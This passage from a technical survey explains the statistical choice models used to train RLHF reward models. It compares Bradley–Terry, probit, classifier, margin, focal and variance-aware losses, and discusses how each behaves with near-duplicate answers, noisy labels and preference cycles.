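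The raters in this example behave sensibly, but the Gumbel derivation fails for them because it assumes that each option has its own independent noise. A rater's fondness for rhyme improves their impression of both A and A′, so it cancels out when they compare the two but not when they compare either with B. Suppose A and B are worth the same and A′ is worth 0.1 more. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.06 when raters compare A′ with A, and 2 when they compare either with B, a normal model predicts that they will choose A′ over A 95% of the time and A′ over B 52% of the time. Each poem can keep a single average score, as long as the amount of noise can differ from pair to pair.

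### Choosing among four options

Near-duplicate answers cause a separate problem when raters pick from a longer list, even if one score per answer reproduces every pairwise preference exactly. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population likes dogs and half likes cats. Given all three options, half the people should still pick "dog", while the cat lovers divide between the two synonyms. Luce's rule instead predicts a third for each word, so adding a synonym for "cat" lowers the predicted share for "dog" from a half to a third.

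This error can reverse a preference in training. Suppose 60% of raters like one kind of answer and 40% like another, and a list contains two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits evenly between its two answers, so each gets 30% of the choices and the third answer gets 40%. A reward model trained on these choices with the softmax loss scores the third answer higher than either popular one by log(40/30), or 0.29. If the list had one answer of each kind, the model would score the popular one higher by log(60/40), or 0.41.

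Xu and colleagues reproduced the reversal with real language models. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give shorter answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also played the raters, under instructions to want an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time, and it picked GPT-4's answers in about 70% of cases whatever the length of the list. The researchers then trained a small reward model on 800 choices:

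- When each choice was between one answer from each model, the reward model predicted about 70% of the test comparisons correctly.
- When each choice was between one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing.

As before, three GPT-4 answers that share 70% of the votes get about 23% each, less than the lone GPT-3.5 answer's 30%. The experiment used simulated raters and a single question, though Xu and colleagues report similar results with other questions.

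They also proved that the failure occurs generally in a simplified setting, where the language model writing the options favours one of two kinds of answer. If it writes the popular kind 80% of the time and raters choose from four samples, their formula implies that training favours the wrong kind whenever the majority who prefer the popular kind is smaller than about 66%. A model that already tends to write what most people want makes the problem worse, because it fills the list with near-duplicates of the popular answer.

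Ziegler and colleagues used this loss in 2019, with four samples from one language model in each list, so their method could have this problem. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, avoids it because the majority cannot divide its votes when each pair has only two answers. Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is not pronounced in standard training on pairs. The logistic formula extends easily from two options to four, but the extension relies on Luce's axiom much more heavily than the pairwise loss does.

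Some methods have the problem even with pairs, because they use a language model's log-probability as the reward, which scores each wording of a message separately. Xu and colleagues give a case in which 60% of people prefer a message that can be worded in 10 ways to one that can be worded in 100 ways. The trained model makes each wording of the popular message 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other, but the popular message still appears only 13% of the time because it has fewer wordings. Xu and colleagues expect this to push such methods towards longer answers, which can be worded in more ways.

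*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) formalizes the concern by requiring that, when the observed win rates match the true ones, adding a near-copy of an existing answer leaves the whole learned reward function unchanged. The corresponding requirement in voting theory is weaker, since adding a clone of a candidate only has to leave the winner the same.

### Tests of the rule on people

Bobu and colleagues tested Luce's rule on 80 people recruited online. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and picked a path from start to goal. One group chose between equally long paths around the left and right of the obstacle, and 47.5% went left. (A third path, through the obstacle, served as an attention check.) The other group saw the same options plus two more paths on the right, similar to the original one there.

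Under Luce's rule, the left path keeps the same odds against each path on the right, 0.905 to 1. With three paths on the right, its share should fall to 0.905/3.905, or 23%, but 41% of the second group chose it. The researchers' model, LESS, gives an option less weight the more similar options it has, and it predicted 47.5%. The result differed significantly from the 23% Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, it comes from only 37 people, and neither model predicted that they would favour one of the three right-hand paths over the others.

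A better model of choice did not always give better estimates of what people want. In simulations, each model inferred preferences more accurately when the simulated person followed that model. Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and measured how much the inferred preferences changed with different samples of alternative paths. In a task that required keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave steadier results than the Boltzmann model from one person's demonstration with samples of up to 100 paths. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, the Boltzmann model was steadier.

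### Reward or regret

The study by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, kept the logistic curve and questioned what goes into it. Christiano and colleagues had added up the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues thought that people also consider where a clip starts and where it ends, and proposed using regret:

regret = (value of the starting point) − (rewards during the clip + value of the end point).

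The value of a position is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from there. Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step earns a reward of −1, so its position has a value of −5. In one clip the van drives two steps closer, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips contain a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The first clip ends at a value of −3, for a regret of 0, and the second ends at −7, for a regret of 4. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people, which is σ(4), will prefer the first clip.

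To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a van crosses a grid, earning $50 for reaching its destination and losing $50 for hitting a sheep. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing participants who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted held-out preferences better than summed reward did, but neither model predicted them well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made.

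The finding supports what a reviewer suspected in 2017, that Christiano and colleagues' raters were judging value more than reward. In comments published by NeurIPS (2017), the reviewer added that this might explain why agents trained on comparisons sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward. A learned reward that contains some value gives an agent an early signal of whether it is making progress. The raters in the driving game Enduro, who favoured any progress towards passing another car, fit this explanation. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a summed-reward model is fitted to the choices of people who judge by regret.

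The objection matters less for single answers from a chatbot. Knox and colleagues show that the two models coincide when both clips start from the same point, both end the task and the task involves no randomness. Two complete answers to one prompt nearly meet those conditions. In a longer conversation, or when an AI agent is partway through a task, raters compare steps that lead to different situations, and the two models can differ.

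### Is it a usable approximation?

Defenders of the model can accept all this and reply that it only has to be accurate enough to give useful rewards. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), who criticize the model in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, agree that researchers use it mainly for practical reasons, since simple models of people keep learning tractable. In this position paper, which reports no experiment, they argue that feedback depends on the person and the setting and changes over time. A doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and a rater's energy and motivation may change during a session. A model with one k for everybody misses these differences.

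Whether they matter depends on how quickly a wrong model of people turns into a wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for demonstrations. Their bad news is a proof that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the reward. The proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset. Their good news is a bound:

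expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour).

The guarantee holds if the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with minimum curvature c. The corresponding curvature for a Bradley–Terry comparison is 0.25 at a reward gap of 0 but only 0.007 at a gap of 5, so this kind of guarantee would be much weaker for pairs with large reward gaps.

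Hong and colleagues also collected landings from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards these players' actual behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell, and small modelling errors did not cause large failures.

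*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which a wrong model of human choice still leads to the right answer. With unlimited demonstrations, assuming Boltzmann choice leads to the right best policy whenever the person takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best ones most often. Assuming that people always act optimally offers no such tolerance. If the goal is to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann assumption tolerates only a wrong value of k. It also fails if the learner is wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future or how the environment works. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, for a wide class of models, even a slight error of either kind breaks the guarantee.

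These results only partly support the reply, because comparisons differ from demonstrations. A Boltzmann model of demonstrations has a separate value for every action in every situation, so it can match any set of action probabilities above zero. A pairwise model can't match every set of win rates, because three answers have three win rates but only two independent reward gaps. This is why it can't fit the birthday poems. A wrong k also matters in RLHF, since rescaling the rewards changes how strongly the KL penalty constrains the policy.

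Large, systematic departures from the model do more damage. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed learning far more than the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away, and the learner wrongly concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes a model that allows for consistent mistakes of this kind and reports that it predicts people's behaviour better than Boltzmann rationality.

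The most direct human evidence for the reply comes from Knox and colleagues, who were arguing against the summed-reward model. They trained rewards on subsets of the human preferences they had collected and measured how well the resulting policies played the delivery game. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal play, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. However, the summed-reward model did this well only with a second batch of clip pairs, which the researchers had collected solely to improve its results. Without that batch, it did worse than a van moving at random.

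For language models, the evidence is indirect. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted new contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, almost as often as two contractors agreed with each other (72.6%). The scores are therefore useful, but a model could do better than the agreement rate. If every pair of answers split the contractors in the same proportion, 72.6% agreement would mean that about 84% of them favoured the same answer, and a model that always picked the majority's choice would be right that often. A reward model can also pick winners well while getting the size of the preference wrong, and RLHF uses the size as well as the order. Checking the sizes would require repeated judgments of the same texts, including triples like the birthday poems, and none of the human studies described here collected them.

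## Would a probit or another loss learn a different reward?

The size of a fitted reward gap depends on both the raters' choices and the link function. If 90% of raters prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry loss fits a gap of 2.20 and a probit loss fits a gap of 1.28. Other losses give other gaps, and some methods use no link function.

### The probit in numbers

The probit model, which Chu and Ghahramani used in 2005, is a random utility model with normal noise instead of Gumbel noise. The unit of reward is arbitrary, so we can choose it to give the difference between two answers' noise a standard deviation of 1:

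P(i preferred to j) = Φ(r_i − r_j).

| Raters who prefer the first answer | Logistic gap | Probit gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.71 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 | 2.24 |

If the ratio between the logistic and probit gaps were constant, the two models would differ only in units. The ratio is nearly constant for preference probabilities up to 90%, and if we multiply the probit gaps by 1.7, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. In the tails, however, the relative difference is large. At a gap of 8.5 on the logistic scale, a person would choose the worse answer about once in 4,900 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 3.5 million under the rescaled probit.

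Chains of comparisons show the same pattern. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the logistic model predicts that 69.2% prefer A to C, and the probit predicts 69.4%. If both rates are 90%, the predictions are 98.8% and 99.5%. A researcher would need roughly a thousand judgments of A against C to tell those two predictions apart, even if they knew the first two rates exactly.

Neither the logistic nor the probit curve is better justified in theory. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives both by assuming that each rater has fixed personal biases and that the only uncertainty is which rater gets the question. A logistic distribution across raters of the difference between a rater's two biases gives Bradley–Terry, and a normal distribution gives the probit. The paper attributes the logistic curve's popularity in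 rating games to a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. The evidence for the better fit comes from chess, not from people judging text.

### What a wrong label does

The tails matter more in training, because the model assigns a wrong label a very low probability. In this table, the slope is the size of the gradient on each score, and a negative gap means the model scored the rejected answer higher.

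| Gap in favour of the chosen answer | Logistic loss | Logistic slope | Probit loss | Probit slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.01 | 0.99 | 15.06 | 5.19 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 6.61 | 3.28 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, but the slope of the probit loss grows roughly linearly with the reward gap. With probit, a single mislabelled pair can therefore contribute as much to the gradient as dozens of ordinary pairs.

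Part of this difference comes from the units, since a probit gap of −5 corresponds to about −8.5 on the logistic scale. After conversion, a pair with a logistic gap of −5 has a probit loss of 6.4 and a slope of 1.9, about twice the logistic slope. Cancelling one such error then takes about seven correctly labelled pairs with a gap of 1 under the probit, and about four under the logistic.

Human preference data has many errors and disagreements, so this is a real argument for the logistic curve. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues went further by allowing for 10% random answers, which cut the slope at a gap of −5 to 0.11, but a probit user could add the same allowance. None of the papers that made the loss standard gives robustness to wrong labels as a reason for choosing the logistic over the probit, although Burges and colleagues made a similar point against squared error in 2005.

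The probit also needs more careful code. Φ(−15) is about 4 × 10⁻⁵¹, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so a program has to compute log Φ directly with a special function.

### Where the curve changes the outcome

Some uses of a reward model depend only on the order of the scores. A developer who generates 16 drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one will keep the same draft after any transformation that preserves the order. If changing the link function only stretched or squeezed the scores, it would not change which draft is kept.

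A probit usually learns nearly the same reward as the logistic model, apart from scale, but the two can rank a pair of answers differently when people have compared those answers only indirectly. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to D, 80% prefer D to C, and 95% prefer B to C, and nobody has compared A with B. Under the logistic model, A is 2.77 above C and B is 2.94 above it, so B ranks first. Under the probit, A is 1.68 above C and B is 1.64 above it, so A ranks first. The order changes only when both models score the two answers almost equally, so choosing the wrong one does little harm.

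Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the choice of loss because it averages rewards. Suppose that a cautious style always yields a decent answer, while a bold style yields an excellent answer a third of the time and a poor one otherwise. Suppose also that 80% of raters prefer decent to poor and 95% prefer excellent to decent. With the reward of a poor answer set to 0, the logistic model gives the bold style an average reward of 1.44 and the cautious style 1.39, while the probit gives them 0.83 and 0.84. The logistic model would therefore push the policy towards the bold style and the probit towards the cautious one, even though both rank the three answers in the same order.

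The size of the rewards also matters because of the KL penalty. As with the probit version of DPO, rescaling β offsets most of the difference in units. If the reference policy writes two answers equally often and one is preferred 99% of the time, the logistic model with β = 1 leads to a policy that writes the better answer 99% of the time, and the probit with β = 1/1.7 leads to one that writes it 98% of the time.

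### Replacing pairs with a plain classifier

If only the order matters, a reward model may not need a theory of choice. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) build an alternative on this idea in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of the 2024 paper.

They first ask why Bradley–Terry works for reward modelling at all. A chatbot leaderboard that uses the model may compare 130 systems more than 1.7 million times, so each system's score rests on thousands of results. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so a dataset with N answers has N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N. Reward models avoid this limit because one network scores every answer, so what it learns from one comparison carries over to similar texts.

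Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, such a network's reward gaps converge to the true ones as the amount of data grows. Their error bound contains a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the preference probability. That factor is 4 for an evenly matched pair and about 100 for a pair with a 99% preference, so lopsided comparisons give little information about the size of the gap.

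Next they argue that developers don't need the size. They define order consistency as the requirement that the learned reward rank any two answers the same way as the true reward:

(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0.

Real labels are noisy, so the proof assumes only that a rater's chance of picking the better answer rises from 50% towards 100% as the true gap between the answers grows. The logistic and probit curves both satisfy this assumption. The proof shows that a model that agrees closely enough with the noisy labels must also agree with the true order.

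The guarantee is weak for human data. If a model matches 99% of the labels, the theorem guarantees at best that it orders 60% of pairs correctly, minus a deduction for pairs on which raters are unreliable. This also requires raters to be about 97% accurate on most pairs, but OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The theorem shows that the goal is coherent, but experiments are needed to show that the method works.

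The method drops the pair. Each winning answer gets the label "won", each losing answer gets the label "lost", and an ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from a single prompt and answer. With f as the classifier's raw output, one comparison contributes

loss = −log σ(f(y_w)) − log(1 − σ(f(y_l))),

and f serves as the reward. For scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the loss is 1.18. If both scores rise by 1, it becomes 1.78, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss would stay at 0.313. The classifier therefore fixes a zero point that Bradley–Terry leaves free. It also ignores the opponent, since a win over a strong answer counts the same as a win over a weak one. In return, developers can use any off-the-shelf classifier, including decision trees, which cannot easily be trained on score differences.

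### What 12,000 runs found

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, which covered six base models, two of Anthropic's public datasets, six levels of label noise, four amounts of data and five random seeds. The reward models were small networks or decision trees that took fixed numerical summaries of the text as input. The researchers scored each reward model by having it choose the best of 500 answers and measuring how much that choice improved on the base model.

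- Across most settings, the classifiers did better than Bradley–Terry, and they lost less as the labels got noisier.
- Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The error rates they tested ran from 5% to 38%.
- With moderate noise, the classifiers kept their lead at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

The labels came from simulated raters. An existing reward model supplied the "true" scores, and the simulated rater picked the better answer with probability σ(β·gap), where gap is the difference between the two answers' scores and β is the rater's accuracy. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a rescaled reward. Since Bradley–Terry did worse than the classifier even on data that satisfied its own assumption, the classifier's advantage must come from how the two methods learn from noisy data, not from a more realistic model of human choice. That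 advantage may not carry over to large models when the whole network is trained on the comparisons.

The test also measured only the choice of the best answer, which suits a method designed to get the order right. Sun and colleagues chose this test over reinforcement learning partly because PPO would have taken too much compute for so many runs. Their results therefore don't show whether the classifier's scores would work as well with a KL penalty, where the size of the scores matters. The experiments didn't include a probit, although the 2024 paper derives one.

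Both approaches learned better reward models when the simulated rater compared answers to different prompts, especially if the answers to each prompt were of similar quality. Pairs from different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the simulated rater made fewer mistakes on them. A human might find such comparisons much harder, for example when judging a good poem against a good explanation of a tax rule.

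### Ratings against comparisons

Another option is to ask people for ratings and train the network to predict them. Böhm and colleagues found a small advantage for training on pairs in 2019, but they derived the pairs from ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) thought a fair comparison needed both kinds of judgment from the same people on the same texts. Their employer, NVIDIA, had already released HelpSteer2, a dataset of ratings.

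For each prompt, three to five annotators rated two answers on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness. Then they marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie, though they could mark both answers as invalid. The strength of the preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness, but when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time.

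The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs and raised a measure of agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88. The filtering removed the close calls and split votes, where the choice of link function and noise model could matter most.

They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each loss and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The regression model minimised the squared error of its predicted helpfulness rating. Two of the Bradley–Terry variants use the strength of the preference, m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

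- margin loss: −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)
- scaled loss: −m · log σ(r_w − r_l)

| Loss | RewardBench score | Score when training starts from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression beat the standard loss by 1.5 points and the scaled loss by 0.3 points, which would be about nine prompts if every prompt counted equally. Wang and colleagues concluded that the data format and type of loss matter little, as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. The standard Bradley–Terry loss discards the strength of each preference, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their nine-point scale.

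Training the regression model further with the scaled loss gave a score of 93.7, better than either method alone. Extrapolating the change in the network's weights raised this to 94.1, the best score on the benchmark in October 2024.

RewardBench tests only whether the better answer scores higher, so it cannot detect when the gap between two scores is too large or too small. Wang and colleagues found that regression scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means a perfectly helpful answer, so a developer can use such a score to decide whether to keep a single text. Their best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are useful only for comparing answers to the same prompt.

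They also built DPO versions of the three pairwise losses. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to difficult prompts, these scored between 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The model they started from scored 55.7, and reinforcement learning with the 94.1 reward model raised that score to 85.0. At least in this setting, which pairwise loss they used mattered far less than the training method.

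### Margin, hinge and focal losses

The margin loss, from Meta's 2023 work on Llama 2, requires the preferred answer to lead by an extra amount before the push to widen the reward gap weakens. The hinge loss from the early robotics work stops widening the gap once the lead reaches 1. A focal loss, first developed for detecting objects in images, multiplies the usual loss by (1 − σ(gap))^k, so that pairs the model already predicts well count for even less. Each of these losses changes the reward gap that a given split of votes produces.

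| Loss | Fitted gap, 60% prefer the first | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Probit | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Margin, m = 1 | 0.73 | 3.10 | 5.59 |
| Focal, k = 2 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 1.71 |
| Hinge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The margin loss widens every reward gap and the focal loss narrows them all. When 90% of raters prefer one answer, a focal-trained model with a gap of 0.82 would predict a 69% preference, so developers could not read its gaps as log odds. The hinge loss captures only which answer the majority prefers, so a 51% majority gets the same gap as a 99% majority. All the other losses in the table give larger majorities larger gaps.

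The scaled loss behaves differently because it counts stronger preferences as extra votes. Suppose 70 raters find A slightly better than B and 30 find B much better than A. The Bradley–Terry loss gives A a reward 0.85 higher than B's. The scaled loss counts each strong preference three times, so A has a weight of 70, B has a weight of 90, and B's reward is 0.25 higher. A developer might want that result, but it depends on a decision, implicit in the formula, about whose preferences should count for more.

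The evidence on margins is mixed. Wang and colleagues saw no gain from a margin over the standard loss without the regression start. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a margin modestly raised the overall score on a role-playing test, from 63.5 to 64.2 with role-playing data alone and from 66.3 to 67.9 when training also included general data.

### A variance for each response

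Every loss discussed so far assigns each response one number, its reward. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the general choice model has a second number, which measures how hard the response is to evaluate, and that standard practice sets this number to 1 for every response. Sun compares this to rating chess, Go and poker players on a single scale.

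A Gaussian reward model restores the second number. It treats the value of a response as normally distributed with mean r and standard deviation s, so that

P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ).

Raters can split almost evenly between two responses because the responses' average values are close or because opinions about them vary widely. A Bradley–Terry model has to represent both cases as a small difference in reward.

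Giving each poem its own variance partly solves the problem of the birthday poems. Raters nearly always preferred the rhyming poem with a repaired line, A′, to the original, A, but split evenly between either one and the free-verse poem, B. The model can fit this by giving B a large variance and the two rhyming poems small ones. This stops working if the data also includes a repaired version of B that 95% of raters prefer to B. B would then need a large variance when compared with A and a small one when compared with its repaired version. Separate variances can't represent the noise that two similar poems share.

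Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify a second difficulty. Doubling every r and every s leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale. Bradley–Terry avoids this by fixing the amount of noise in advance.

Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels for each response, showing whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Two thresholds are enough because there are two unknowns, the average quality r and the amount of disagreement s. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second, the only solution is r = 1 and s = 1. If the chances are 69% and 50%, then r = 1 and s = 2, so the average quality is the same but there is more disagreement.

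Fang and colleagues trained small Llama models on four datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair, using the share of votes as the label. Without the extra labels, the Gaussian model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry. At 3 billion parameters, the Gaussian model scored 73.2% on RewardBench and Bradley–Terry 71.7% after training on one dataset, and 78.7% and 79.4% after training on another. With the extra labels, accuracy rose to between 78% and 84% for those two datasets.

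The improvement may have less to do with variance than the method's name suggests. The threshold labels came from a strong existing reward model or from DeepSeek's language models acting as judges, and the Bradley–Terry baseline didn't use them. Some of the gain probably comes from the judges' knowledge. The gain also varied by test. With the first dataset, Bradley–Terry scored 59.3% on a second benchmark of human preferences, compared with 58.2% for the version with labels from DeepSeek's smaller model.

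The downstream results support modelling variance more strongly. When Fang and colleagues picked the best of several answers, they got better results by penalising uncertain ones, ranking answers on a low quantile of the estimated distribution instead of its mean. In PPO training, the anchored models stayed stable, while the plain Gaussian model soon degraded as the policy exploited its errors. A flexible noise model without enough data to estimate it well could therefore be worse than a rigid one.

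*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a language model to assign a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, so that the preferred answer's rating is likely to exceed the other's. This distribution can capture more than a mean and a variance, such as two peaks when half the raters love an answer and half dislike it. When the researchers replaced this loss with Bradley–Terry in the same 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points across their benchmarks, about the size of the gain Wang and colleagues got from their scaled loss.

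The ratings also have a fixed scale. With added labels of good, normal or bad, the model rated most high-quality answers between 7 and 9 and most poor ones between 1 and 3. These labels lowered its RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9, which the researchers blamed on errors in the labels, which came mainly from an AI system.

### When the probit is easier

Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026) chose the probit for its mathematical properties. Their system, described in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, helps a user find a suitable language model by showing responses from two models at a time and asking which is better. The user answers only a few questions, so the system must track how uncertain its estimate of each model is and use that to choose the next pair. It tracks this uncertainty with a Gaussian process, as Chu and Ghahramani did.

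The advantage appears when the system predicts a choice. Its estimate of the gap between two models is itself uncertain, so it has to average the probability of a preference over all the plausible gaps. If the estimate is normal with mean m and variance v, and the user's noise has variance 1 on the difference, the average has an exact form:

P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ( m / √(1 + v) ).

Under the probit, the predicted preference is 84% when the estimated gap is 1 and there is no uncertainty. With a variance of 3, it falls to 69%. The logistic curve has no exact formula for this average over the uncertainty, although there are good approximations. Even with the probit, Nguyen and colleagues need an approximation to keep the estimates normal after each answer.

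They give these reasons in an appendix, where they also reject the Plackett–Luce model as unnecessary for pairs. Their argument depends on having few comparisons and needing to measure uncertainty. Reward models for RLHF are usually trained by gradient descent on tens of thousands of comparisons, and Nguyen and colleagues write that Bradley–Terry models are particularly effective in that kind of setting.

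## What does the loss recover when its assumption fails?

When no set of scores fits everyone's choices, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss still produces a compromise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove which compromise this is in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

### The nearest Bradley–Terry model

Suppose a share p of raters prefers the first of two answers, and the reward model predicts a share q. The average loss on that pair is

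−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) is the loss of a perfect prediction, q = p. The other term, p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), is the KL divergence between the true and predicted shares. Training can change only the KL term. Over a whole dataset, minimising the loss therefore means minimising

sum over pairs of (how often raters compare the pair) × KL(p ‖ q).

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, giving the most weight to the pairs that raters compare most often. If some Bradley–Terry model matches those preferences exactly, training recovers it. Pairs that raters never compare have no weight, so the predictions for them depend entirely on scores learned from other pairs.

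Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 16 items. They built one set of preferences from Bradley–Terry scores and a second that no scores can reproduce, designing both to have the same nearest Bradley–Terry model. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the first set but was still 6.6 points for the second.

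### When the fit is exact

The Bradley–Terry model fits exactly only when the odds for every pair equal a ratio of two strengths. Pukdee and colleagues found that a developer can guarantee this by drawing the winning answer from a "good" source and, independently, the losing answer from a "bad" source.

If the good source writes answer y with probability p₊(y) and the bad source writes it with probability p₋(y), the pair "y beats z" appears with probability p₊(y) · p₋(z), and "z beats y" with probability p₊(z) · p₋(y). Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of two strengths, so the score is

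r(y) = log [ p₊(y) / p₋(y) ].

Suppose the good source writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the bad source writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The scores are 0.916, 0 and −0.916. "A beats B" then appears with probability 0.15 and "B beats A" with probability 0.06, so A wins 71% of the comparisons between them, which matches σ(0.916).

Developers who generate synthetic pairs with a stronger and a weaker language model meet this condition if they draw the two answers separately. However, the exact fit then describes how the two models differ. If the stronger model uses more bullet points, bullet points raise the score, whether or not people like them.

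Pukdee and colleagues give edited answers as a warning sign. A winner made by repairing the loser is not an independent draw. The earlier pair of rhyming birthday poems is an example, since one is the other with a clumsy line repaired.

### A cycle

Preferences that form a cycle violate stochastic transitivity, the requirement that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

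Suppose answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and raters compare the three pairs equally often. Each answer then wins half its comparisons overall. Equal scores predict this, so the gradient is zero when the scores are equal. Because the loss is convex, equal scores minimize it. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair and has a loss of 0.693 per comparison. A model free to predict 70% for each pair would have a loss of 0.611, and collecting more comparisons would not reduce this difference.

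When raters compare some pairs more often than others, the loss gives a ranking, but an arbitrary one. If they compare A with B and B with C ten times as often as C with A, the best fit ranks A first and C last. It predicts that 78% of people prefer A to C, although 70% prefer C to A. If A and B were the rarely compared pair, B would come first.

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. If three raters rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of those three preferences, so pooling consistent raters can't produce a cycle stronger than 67% on all three pairs. A 70% cycle therefore requires some raters who are inconsistent themselves.

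Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, asked whether a network that distinguishes answers more finely would fit such preferences better. They split the excess loss, meaning the loss above that of a perfect prediction, into a part that comes from treating different answers as the same and a part that comes from giving each remaining answer a single score. In the 67% cycle, the excess is 0.057. All of it comes from the merging if the network cannot tell A from C, and all of it comes from the single scores if the network distinguishes all three answers, so the finer network fits no better.

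Dong and colleagues also tested two pretrained text encoders on three real datasets of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they increased the size of the representation, the loss from merging fell and the loss from using a single score rose. The total of the two losses was often lowest at an intermediate size.

### Pooling people who disagree

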